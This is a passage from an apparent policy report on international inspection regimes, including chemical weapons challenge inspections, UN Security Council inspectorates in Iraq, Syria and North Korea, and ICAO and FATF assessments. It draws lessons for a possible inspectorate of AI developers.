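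The last step, a finding against B, has a different voting rule. The council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, so the finding needs 28 votes, whereas 11 members are enough to protect an inspection that the other 30 want to stop. A team could therefore enter easily, find a weapon, and report to a council that cannot agree to act. Every government would still receive the report, and any of them could impose its own sanctions.

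The 108 hours are the procedure's most obvious weakness. B could use them to clean the plant, though chemical traces are hard to remove completely and inspectors would watch the exits for part of that time.

### Managed access

In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections anywhere, at any time. American and other officials later reconsidered what that would mean for their own weapons laboratories. British officials rehearsed challenge inspections at military sites in the late 1980s, and the experience helped produce the compromise known as managed access.

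Under the Annex, B may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Inspectors can run their instruments in a mode that reports only matches with a library of these chemicals, so they learn nothing about a company's other products. B can also ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a room.

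A host that uses these rights to limit access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. A host that covers a machine, for example, might let inspectors test the pipes that lead to it. The test-ban treaty has similar provisions, and the CTBTO's text forbids a host from using them to conceal a violation.

Nobody on site can overrule a host that hides too much from inspectors. The inspectors can only report what they were refused, and the council can then draw a conclusion. Managed access therefore works best when a narrow measurement can answer the question, such as a test for a banned chemical. An AI inspectorate would need similar measurements, such as a way to confirm how much computing a training run used without looking at the developer's code.

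### Why nobody has asked

Between 1997 and July 2025 no state requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state requested an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's other emergency procedure, in that period either. Reports on the most serious new case, in Sudan, mention no request up to late November 2026.

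The OPCW's explanation is that negotiators designed both procedures for a different political environment, and that governments have since asked for ad hoc missions instead. The secretariat has carried out such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. This explains a good deal, but the United Kingdom and Germany invited the missions to their own territory, where a poisoning had happened or a victim was being treated. Those missions did not provide the access to the suspected perpetrator's laboratories that a challenge inspection is meant to provide.

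A second explanation is that the accuser takes most of the risk. It has to disclose some of its intelligence, and if the site is clean, the report will help the accused. A government that is already certain of a violation, and can impose sanctions by itself, gains little from asking for an inspection. Fear of retaliation may also matter. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the Convention at Guantanamo Bay, but it has never asked for an inspection there either. Governments with their own military sites may not want anyone to set the precedent.

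Quiet consultations have probably settled some doubts, and one could argue that they have settled most. The repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria after it joined the Convention in 2013 is strong evidence against the view that the procedure has worked as a deterrent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after the attack on Douma, instead of launching air strikes.

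Challenge inspections would also face practical obstacles. By May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies a team could use. Twenty had given no usable answer about visas. These gaps would slow a team down, but they can hardly explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection.

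Sudan is the best case for comparing the explanations. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the army's commander over alleged chemical attacks, without publishing its evidence. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Sudan denied the charge and complained that Washington had not raised it through the OPCW. On 4 June 2025 Mauritania asked the council to take up the matter (*Note Verbale*, Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW, 2025). Mauritania used a less confrontational part of Article IX, under which the council asks the accused state for an explanation within ten days. That October, Human Rights Watch called for an OPCW investigation that could include a challenge inspection, according to MyJoyOnline.

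That same month, the director-general told the council that the secretariat cannot initiate any investigation (OPCW, 2025). In July 2026 the American delegation demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors and rejected Sudan's national inquiry as a substitute, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026), although the delegation could have filed a request that day. Two months later, after American newspapers had described a secret programme to make chlorine bombs, the OPCW confirmed only that several countries had sought clarification, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026).

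The voting rule was not the obstacle. Western states, including the United States, hold ten of the council's 41 seats. If the United States had made the request, the other nine could have ensured that it went ahead by not voting to stop it, because Sudan also had a seat and could not have taken part in the vote. The evidence fits the second explanation better. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said nobody had shared detailed information with the secretariat and invited members to do so confidentially. Governments that will not show their evidence even in confidence are unlikely to put it in a formal request.

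The accusers also disagreed about the remedy. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain told the same conference that Sudan should complete a credible national investigation, an idea the United States had dismissed in July. For Ukraine, Britain asked the OPCW to identify who had used chemicals there, which the secretariat has had the power to do since 2018. The war in Sudan is another reason for caution, since a government may not want to send inspectors where nobody can guarantee their safety.

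### How private American firms come under inspection

Most of the OPCW's industrial work is routine. Inspectors have made several thousand visits to chemical plants, many of them privately owned, after companies declared through their governments what they make or use. Plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals usually get 48 hours' notice, and others get 120. American chemical manufacturers supported the Convention and helped work out its inspection rules, partly because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with states that haven't joined.

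Congress applied the treaty to companies through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. American officials must first ask the owner for consent to an inspection, and the owner may refuse without giving a reason. The government can then ask a judge for a warrant. The Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away.

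For a routine inspection, the judge issues an administrative warrant. Officials have to show that the plant falls under the rules and that the inspectors selected it properly, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection that the owner refuses, the Senate required a criminal search warrant when it consented to ratification in April 1997. That warrant requires probable cause, meaning specific grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. The foreign government that requested the inspection would have to supply those grounds, possibly from secret intelligence, and an American judge would have to accept them before the treaty's 108 hours ran out.

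The warrant can be reconciled with the Convention, whose Annex requires hosts to grant the greatest possible access while taking account of their constitutional rules on property and searches. The test-ban treaty has a similar clause. But the 1998 act also allows the president to deny any inspection of an American facility that may threaten national security interests. This exception is much harder to reconcile, because Article IX obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection and the Convention allows no reservations to its articles. The president could therefore refuse an inspection even after the foreign government requesting it had gathered its 11 abstentions in The Hague. No president has had to choose between the exception and the Convention, because no government has requested a challenge inspection.

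The Senate added a condition that samples collected in the United States may not be sent abroad for analysis. The OPCW normally uses approved laboratories in different states so that governments need not trust any single one. For American samples, it would have to use its portable laboratory on the site or an approved American laboratory. The condition protects companies from industrial espionage, but a foreign accuser would have good reason to doubt a result from the host's own laboratory. Other governments can demand the same exemption, and inspectors would then lose an independent check where they most need it.

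The act also lets companies seek compensation from the American government if they lose trade secrets through the misconduct of OPCW staff, a remedy the treaty lacks. The government is easier to sue than the OPCW, which has legal immunity.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them, in talks led by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Under his draft of March 2001, states would declare certain laboratories and plants, and a new organisation would pay short visits to some of them, chosen at random. It could also investigate suspected breaches. The draft broadly combined the two voting rules compared above. An investigation of a facility needed a majority vote to start, while an investigation of suspected use would go ahead unless enough members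 voted to stop it.

American pharmaceutical companies opposed the random visits. Their trade association argued that biological secrets are harder to protect than chemical ones. A company may spend years breeding a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a competitor who obtained a few cells could grow the strain. The types and arrangement of equipment can also reveal how a process works. Firms also feared for their reputations, because the public might take any visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

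Supporters replied that managed access existed for this problem. Under the draft, the host would have controlled what visitors saw on a random visit, and the visitors could not have taken samples. British officials had rehearsed inspections at pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s and concluded that companies could protect their secrets while answering the inspectors' questions.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no redrafting would save it. He argued that it would put national security and commercial secrets at risk yet do little to catch violators. These complaints can both be true, though critics found them inconsistent. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and its operators can sterilise it within hours. The strain, the process and the purpose would distinguish the two uses, but these are the things a drug company most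 wants to hide. The British trials were better evidence against the complaint about secrets than against the complaint about detection, because a rehearsal at a compliant plant cannot show that inspectors would catch a violator.

AI developers could make a stronger version of the same objection. The file that holds a trained model's parameters can be copied completely, like a strain of bacteria, and a rival could use the copy immediately.

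The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. In December 2001 the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. They have never returned to the draft, although a working group set up in 2022 began discussing verification again.

A majority could have tried to bypass the objection, as one did with the test-ban treaty. India blocked that text in August 1996 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, which also decides by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and India, which is one of them, has not signed it.

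## Inspection teams made and ended by the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can create an inspection team by resolution and order a state to admit it, without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. It did so for Iraq in 1991 and 1999. It also created a team to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria and a panel to monitor the sanctions on North Korea, but Russia later ended both with vetoes.

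### Nine votes and no veto

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a decision needs nine votes in favour and the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, a permanent member blocks a resolution only by voting no. In January 2020 the Council adopted a resolution with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining, which had happened only three times before, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference website.

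The veto does not apply to procedural matters, but members have disagreed about what counts as procedural. In September 1959 the Council, which then had eleven members, voted ten to one to set up a subcommittee to look into Laos's complaint of attacks from North Vietnam. The Soviet Union said its no vote was a veto, but the Council's president ruled the matter procedural. The subcommittee could work because Laos had asked for help and let it in. A procedural vote could not have forced an unwilling host to admit it.

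To impose inspections on a state, the Council needs a substantive decision, usually under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace and allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. The Charter's ban on UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. Governments accepted these powers when they joined the UN, so they have little legal basis for refusing inspections.

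Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The United States and China, both permanent members, could each block an order to admit inspectors of AI developers. The chemical weapons council, by contrast, excludes both the accusing and the accused state from its decision on a challenge inspection.

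### Iraq: access without a vote

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire by 12 votes to one, with Cuba against and two abstentions. *Security Council resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq had just lost a war and accepted the terms within days. An oil embargo was to stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

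UNSCOM could pick a site without a vote or the host's agreement, so it had far more freedom than the inspectors under any treaty described above. Later that year the Council demanded unrestricted access to all areas, records and vehicles, and in another resolution it confirmed that UNSCOM could also choose where to fly surveillance aircraft.

By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Its inspectors also exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. They traced purchases of nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. But Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping full records, so UNSCOM could not establish how many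 of the missing weapons still existed.

Iraq often delayed the inspectors or kept them out of buildings. In late 1997 it expelled the Americans among them and declared a group of presidential sites off limits on grounds of sovereignty and dignity. The sites contained palaces and more than a thousand other buildings. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated a compromise under which senior diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. The Council endorsed it and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences" for Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. The inspectors visited all eight sites that spring and found no banned weapons, but Iraq had had months to prepare and had emptied many of the buildings.

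Annan negotiated managed access under the threat of bombing, although the original mandate had provided for access without conditions. His agreement got inspectors in, but it also gave Iraq reason to expect that refusing access would lead to better terms.

### Spying through the inspectors

Iraq accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence, and the charge turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM had little intelligence capacity of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. From the mid-1990s, its staff intercepted the communications of Iraqi security units that they suspected of hiding weapons. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help locate him.

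American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on the Iraqi military, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections to learn things outside the mandate, including Saddam's movements. Iran's fear that inspectors' reports help the United States choose targets therefore has a precedent.

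Iraq might not have cooperated even with a team that did no eavesdropping, since it had hidden weapons from the start, years before the eavesdropping began. But the reports led governments that had defended UNSCOM to stop supporting it, and inspectors need such support when a host refuses them entry.

By then UNSCOM had lost its access. Iraq stopped cooperating during 1998. The inspectors left in December, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back.

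### UNMOVIC and the months before the war

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The Council also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had used staff on loan from governments. UNMOVIC was led by Hans Blix, who had requested the special inspection in North Korea in 1993 as head of the IAEA. He accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

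Iraq rejected the resolution and kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It agreed to admit inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war. In November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The new resolution gave inspectors immediate access to every site and cancelled the special procedure for presidential sites. Inspectors could also interview Iraqis in private, even abroad, and freeze movement in and out of a site during an inspection.

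UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and its withdrawal on 18 March 2003. It found fewer than 20 empty chemical warheads. It also found that one type of Iraqi missile flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

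Inspectors had not found stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they could not rule them out. Iraq still could not document what had happened to its anthrax, its nerve agent VX and thousands of chemical bombs. Blix said the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed a resolution setting Iraq a deadline, but withdrew it because they lacked nine votes and France had promised a veto. The invasion began on 20 March. An American-led survey concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles when it was invaded and had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991.

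The inspectors' reports were more accurate than the claims of the governments that went to war. Blix reported what was missing from Iraq's accounts without claiming that the weapons existed. His mandate gave him excellent access, but the resolutions didn't specify how much unexplained material counted as a breach, or how much time inspectors should get to explain it. The Council never voted on what he had found.

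### Syria: a team that expired

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. After reports of new attacks, the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a second team, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN, to name those responsible. *Strengthening Global Regimes* (Anthony, 2020) quotes the team's mandate, which covered "individuals, entities, groups, or governments". The mandate lasted one year, and the Council renewed it for another in 2016.

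The team blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the armed group Islamic State for two others. It next investigated the attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town where sarin had killed dozens of people. The report was due on 26 October 2017. Two days earlier, the Council voted on extending the team's mandate by a year, although Russia wanted to discuss the report first, according to Gulf Times. In the report, the team then held Syria responsible, and the Council voted three more times in November.

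| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | One more year, proposed by the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | One more year on Russia's terms, proposed by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | 30 more days, proposed by Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

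The counts come from the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Old Dominion University (2017), UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* and Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017). Bolivia joined Russia in voting against the three other proposals. The team's mandate expired at midnight on 17 November.

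Russia argued that the investigation was unsound. Its draft resolution, which Bolivia put to the vote, criticised the team for not visiting the sites of attacks and for gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who has held each sample. According to the United Nations, the draft would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and to Shayrat, the airbase from which the bomber allegedly took off. The criticism had some substance, since the team had considered Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit and had visited Shayrat without taking samples. The team relied partly on a chemical comparison that linked the sarin to Syria's old stockpile.

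But a government that only wanted better methods could have accepted Japan's proposed 30-day extension, which would have allowed time to review them. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* notes that Russia had supported the team's creation and rejected its findings after the team blamed Russia's Syrian ally.

### North Korea: sanctions without their monitors

The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009 to help a committee of its members monitor the sanctions on the country's weapons programmes. The secretary-general appointed the panel's eight experts, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. North Korea never let the panel into the country, so it was not an inspectorate in the usual sense. The panel traced ships, companies and payments using satellite images, shipping records and other governments' answers to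 its questions. Twice a year it reported to the committee on how North Korea evaded the sanctions and who had helped.

In March 2024 the Council put off a vote on the panel's annual renewal to allow more negotiation. The vote took place on 28 March, with 13 members in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had said that the panel added no value and played along with Western governments, according to China Daily (2024). Russia also wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves each year.

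The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain gave a different explanation in a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024). They said Russia wanted to silence investigations into its own breaches because it was seeking North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. Their account is plausible, whatever the quality of the panel's other work, because the panel had been investigating those transfers before Russia ended its work with a single vote.

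The sanctions remained in force, as the Associated Press (2024) pointed out. They have no end date, so Russia would need nine votes and the assent of the United States, Britain and France to lift them, whereas it could end the panel just by blocking the renewal of its one-year term.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October, covered North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency and the IT workers it places abroad under false identities. No veto can end this team, but it has no authority from the UN, and its other members are all allies or partners of the United States. Governments outside the group can more easily dismiss its reports as one side's case, and they have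 no duty to answer its questions.

### The OPCW vote of June 2018

After the Syria team expired, Britain and its allies looked for a body in which Russia had no veto. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes every OPCW member, decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if it cannot reach consensus. Eleven states requested a special session, and 152 attended it in The Hague in June 2018.

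Britain proposed that the Secretariat should identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), members voted down five amendments and then adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, gives the number of abstentions as 26. The base of the count decided the outcome:

| If two-thirds applied to | Votes needed | Result with 82 votes |
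|---|---|---|
| Members voting yes or no (the actual rule) | 71 of 106 | Passes |
| The same members plus those abstaining | 88 of 132 | Fails |
| All members of the OPCW | 129 of 193 | Fails |

As Russia later argued, 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but this does not affect whether the vote was valid under the Convention.

Russia's legal objection was more serious. On the day of the vote, Kalamanov (2018) argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign responsibility for violations, and that members could add one only by amending the Convention. He also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that assigning responsibility is an important part of that power. An amendment to the Convention fails if any member votes against it at the amendment conference, so if members had accepted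 Russia's argument, Russia or Syria could have blocked the proposal alone.

Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, supports much of the legal objection. He cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that a correctly counted vote does not validate a decision outside an organisation's powers. An organisation may do things its treaty does not mention, but only if they belong to a kind of activity that the treaty authorises. In his view, attribution is a different kind of activity, because the OPCW's inspectors verify whether a state possesses chemical weapons, while attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict.

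Supporters replied that attribution fell within the Convention. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, relies on Article VIII, which requires the Conference to oversee the Convention's implementation and review compliance with it. The text also cites a paragraph of the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information they collect that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The decision copies this language in asking the Secretariat to report information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

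The paragraph weakens Orakhelashvili's distinction because it shows that inspectors' duties already extended from possession to use, and from use to origin. The Convention also bans use, and an organisation can hardly review compliance with that ban if it is never allowed to ask who broke it. Russia's point about the Security Council is even weaker, because the Charter gives the Council primary but not sole responsibility for peace, and naming a culprit in a report does not coerce anyone.

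The objectors have a fair point about consent. States that joined in the 1990s accepted a duty to report information about origin if inspectors happened to find it, and a permanent team that looks for culprits goes considerably further. India, which is not an ally of Syria, voted against the decision, and its embassy in the Netherlands published its explanation that attribution must remain strictly within the Convention. The objection reflects the fear that a mandate will grow, and in this case a majority vote expanded it. No court has ruled on the decision.

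### What the new team has reported

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It gathers facts and names a perpetrator if the evidence gives "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The OPCW's governing bodies then decide whether a state has breached the Convention. The team cannot compel evidence, and for the first five years Syria refused to recognise its authority or admit it, so it worked from samples, witnesses, satellite images and the remains of munitions.

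| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force, with sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine; 43 people killed |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State, with mustard agent |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |

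The fifth report, by the OPCW (2026), was the first for which Syria cooperated. President Bashar al-Assad had fled in December 2024, and the new government gave investigators full access to the country and official documents. They concluded that a helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in a cave system, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more. The team had reached its earlier conclusions about the Syrian air force without such access, so this finding is useful support for them, though it concerns a different attack.

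The first report led to consequences that the Security Council would not have approved. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council accepted the main findings and stated that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. The vote was 29 to three with nine abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed 28 votes to pass. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done so to any member. Stronger measures, such as sanctions that bind every state, would still have needed the Security Council's approval.

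### Mandates that lapse and mandates that last

The teams' founding texts differ in whether they set an end date, and the veto works in opposite directions depending on the answer.

| Team | End date in its mandate | What a single permanent member could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | None | Block its closure | Replaced in 1999 |
| UNMOVIC | None | Block its closure | Closed in 2007 |
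| Joint Investigative Mechanism | One year, renewable | End it at the next renewal | Expired in 2017 |
| North Korea panel | About one year, renewable | End it at the next renewal | Expired in 2024 |
| Investigation and Identification Team | None | Nothing alone | Still reporting in 2026 |

A veto can end an inspection team by blocking the renewal of its mandate, or keep the team going if the mandate has no end date. UNMOVIC's mandate had no end date. Its inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but the commission existed for four more years because closing it required a new resolution, which the Council adopted in June 2007 with Russia abstaining.

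An open-ended mandate can be unfair to the state under inspection. The oil embargo on Iraq could end only through a new Council decision, which the United States or Britain could veto. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that her government did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq then had less to gain from cooperating with inspectors, because disarmament alone would not end the sanctions. The 1999 offer of 120-day suspensions was meant to fix this, but the Council would have had to renew each one, so Iraq would still have depended on the same permanent members.

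End dates also make it easier to create a team. A permanent member is more likely to accept an investigation of its ally if it can stop the investigation a year later. Russia voted for the Syria team in 2015 on those terms, and might well have vetoed a permanent one. But this meant the team could continue only as long as Russia accepted its findings.

The OPCW's team has no end date, but it needs money, and its opponents have used budget votes to oppose it. In October 2018, a budget that included the new work fell one vote short in the Executive Council, with 27 votes for, five against and eight abstentions, McLeish reports. The following month the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. The Conference counts only yes and no votes, but the budget would have passed even if every abstaining state had voted against it.

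## Aviation, money laundering and health: assessing states with their agreement

The Security Council could order Iraq to admit inspectors, and an embargo and the threat of bombing backed the order. Three civil bodies have no such power and need a state's agreement to send in a team. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments supervise aviation safety, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates their defences against money laundering, and the World Health Organization (WHO) investigates outbreaks. Very few governments refuse ICAO's auditors or FATF's evaluators, but China admitted a WHO team to Wuhan in 2021 only on terms it had helped to write, and then refused the plan for a second phase.

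The aviation and money-laundering teams mainly assess the state rather than its companies. An ICAO auditor asks whether the national regulator inspects airlines properly, and visits an airline mostly to check the regulator's work. One proposal would use the same arrangement for national AI regulators.

### Aviation: from invited assessments to universal audits

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state licenses its own pilots and certifies its own aircraft. Other states must recognise those certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so passengers depend on foreign regulators. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the United States began assessing foreign regulators itself. At ICAO's Assembly that year, delegates worried that some states seemed unable to supervise safety, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit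 Programme (USOAP)*, an aviation reference page.

ICAO at first assessed only the states that asked, and kept the results confidential. States with the weakest regulators had the least reason to apply. In October 1998 the Assembly, in which every member has one vote, passed resolution A32-11, which provided for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized safety audits of all Contracting States" (quoted in a later ICAO paper). Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal that year, described the audits as the organisation's first "enforcement" powers over its then 185 members. The audits began in January 1999.

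ICAO's audits need each government's agreement, even though they are called mandatory. An Assembly resolution cannot give auditors a right to enter a ministry, and amending the Convention would have taken years and bound only the states that ratified the amendment. ICAO instead asked each government to sign a memorandum of understanding. The government promises access to its officials, files and facilities. ICAO promises to give advance notice, let the government comment on a draft report, and handle confidential information carefully. A government that declined to sign would defy the Assembly without clearly breaking the Convention.

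Governments worried that rivals would exploit audit results, since a state could cite a bad audit to keep a competitor's airline off a profitable route. ICAO's members therefore agreed that nobody should use the audits for anything except safety, FlightGlobal reported at the time. ICAO cannot enforce that promise, but governments had put their complaint about bias on record before the first audit.

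Auditors work through several hundred standard questions about the "critical elements" of a state's oversight. They ask whether the regulator has real legal powers and enough qualified staff, whether it checks airlines both before and after licensing them, and whether anyone fixes the problems its inspectors find. They then ask for evidence, such as the file on a particular airline. The first audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. According to ICAO's history of the programme, ICAO extended the audits to all its safety-related standards in 2005 and carried out about 40 a year until the end of 2010, with every member required to host at least one. It now monitors states continuously and chooses where to send teams according to risk.

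Publication came later than access, and other governments at first received only summaries. In 2006 the heads of the national aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish results with each state's consent, and that from March 2008 it would also name the states that had withheld consent. Withholding consent then looked like an admission of poor results, and most governments agreed to publication. ICAO's website now shows how each state scored in each area.

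### What a red flag costs

The most serious result is a "significant safety concern". ICAO issues one when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international flights. The state gets a short period to answer or correct the problem. If it does neither, ICAO tells all other members, and later the public.

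ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine a government. Failing to meet a standard is not in itself a breach, because Article 38 of the Convention lets states depart from standards if they notify ICAO. According to an ICAO paper, a committee of the Assembly took this view but added that the Council, ICAO's governing body, must report any failure to carry out its recommendations or determinations. The penalty comes from other governments, which control their own airspace and can refuse a foreign airline new routes.

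In January 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without properly checking them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a red flag in June. In December the United States lowered Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new American services. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its international airlines one by one. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025. When other states impose penalties based on an audit, they decide when to lift them, so the auditor cannot control how long the penalties last.

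The audits changed Thai institutions within two years. Their effect on accidents worldwide is harder to isolate, because rich states tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as good audit scores. ICAO's Assembly noted in a 2013 resolution that several members had still not managed to set up satisfactory oversight. Some of them lack money and engineers, which pressure cannot supply.

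### How a money-laundering evaluation runs

The G7 governments created FATF in 1989 without a founding treaty. Its members, now about 40, write recommendations on how to stop criminals, terrorists and weapons programmes from using banks and companies. Regional bodies modelled on FATF apply the same recommendations elsewhere, so the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Members assess one another in turn, and the assessors are mostly officials lent by other governments.

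The timetable below comes from the procedures for the current round of evaluations, in the version that FATF released before the round began.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Seven months before the visit | The state reports changes to its laws and institutions |
| Six months before | Assessors send the state and outside reviewers a draft note on which risks they will concentrate on |
| Four months before | The state sends evidence that its system works in practice |
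| The visit, usually 13 to 16 working days | Nine or ten days of meetings, then a written summary of the main findings before the team leaves |
| The next ten weeks | Assessors write a first draft with ratings in six weeks, and the state has four to comment |
| At least eight weeks before the plenary | The two sides meet to settle what they can |
| Six weeks before the plenary | All members receive the draft |
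| At least 27 weeks after the visit | The plenary, the meeting of all members, discusses the report |

Assessors give two sets of ratings. One covers the state's laws and rules, each graded as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, as FinIntegrity explains. The other covers 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate laundering and confiscate the proceeds. The second set is harder to prepare for, because a state can pass a good law the month before the visit but cannot produce years of prosecutions in that time.

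The host arranges the programme, which gives it some influence over what the team sees, but the procedures limit that influence. Assessors can request extra meetings, and they can talk to banks without an official present if they think the official would make people less frank. The assessors and the state should agree, if possible, on which areas to examine most closely, but the assessors make the final decision.

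### Who can change a rating

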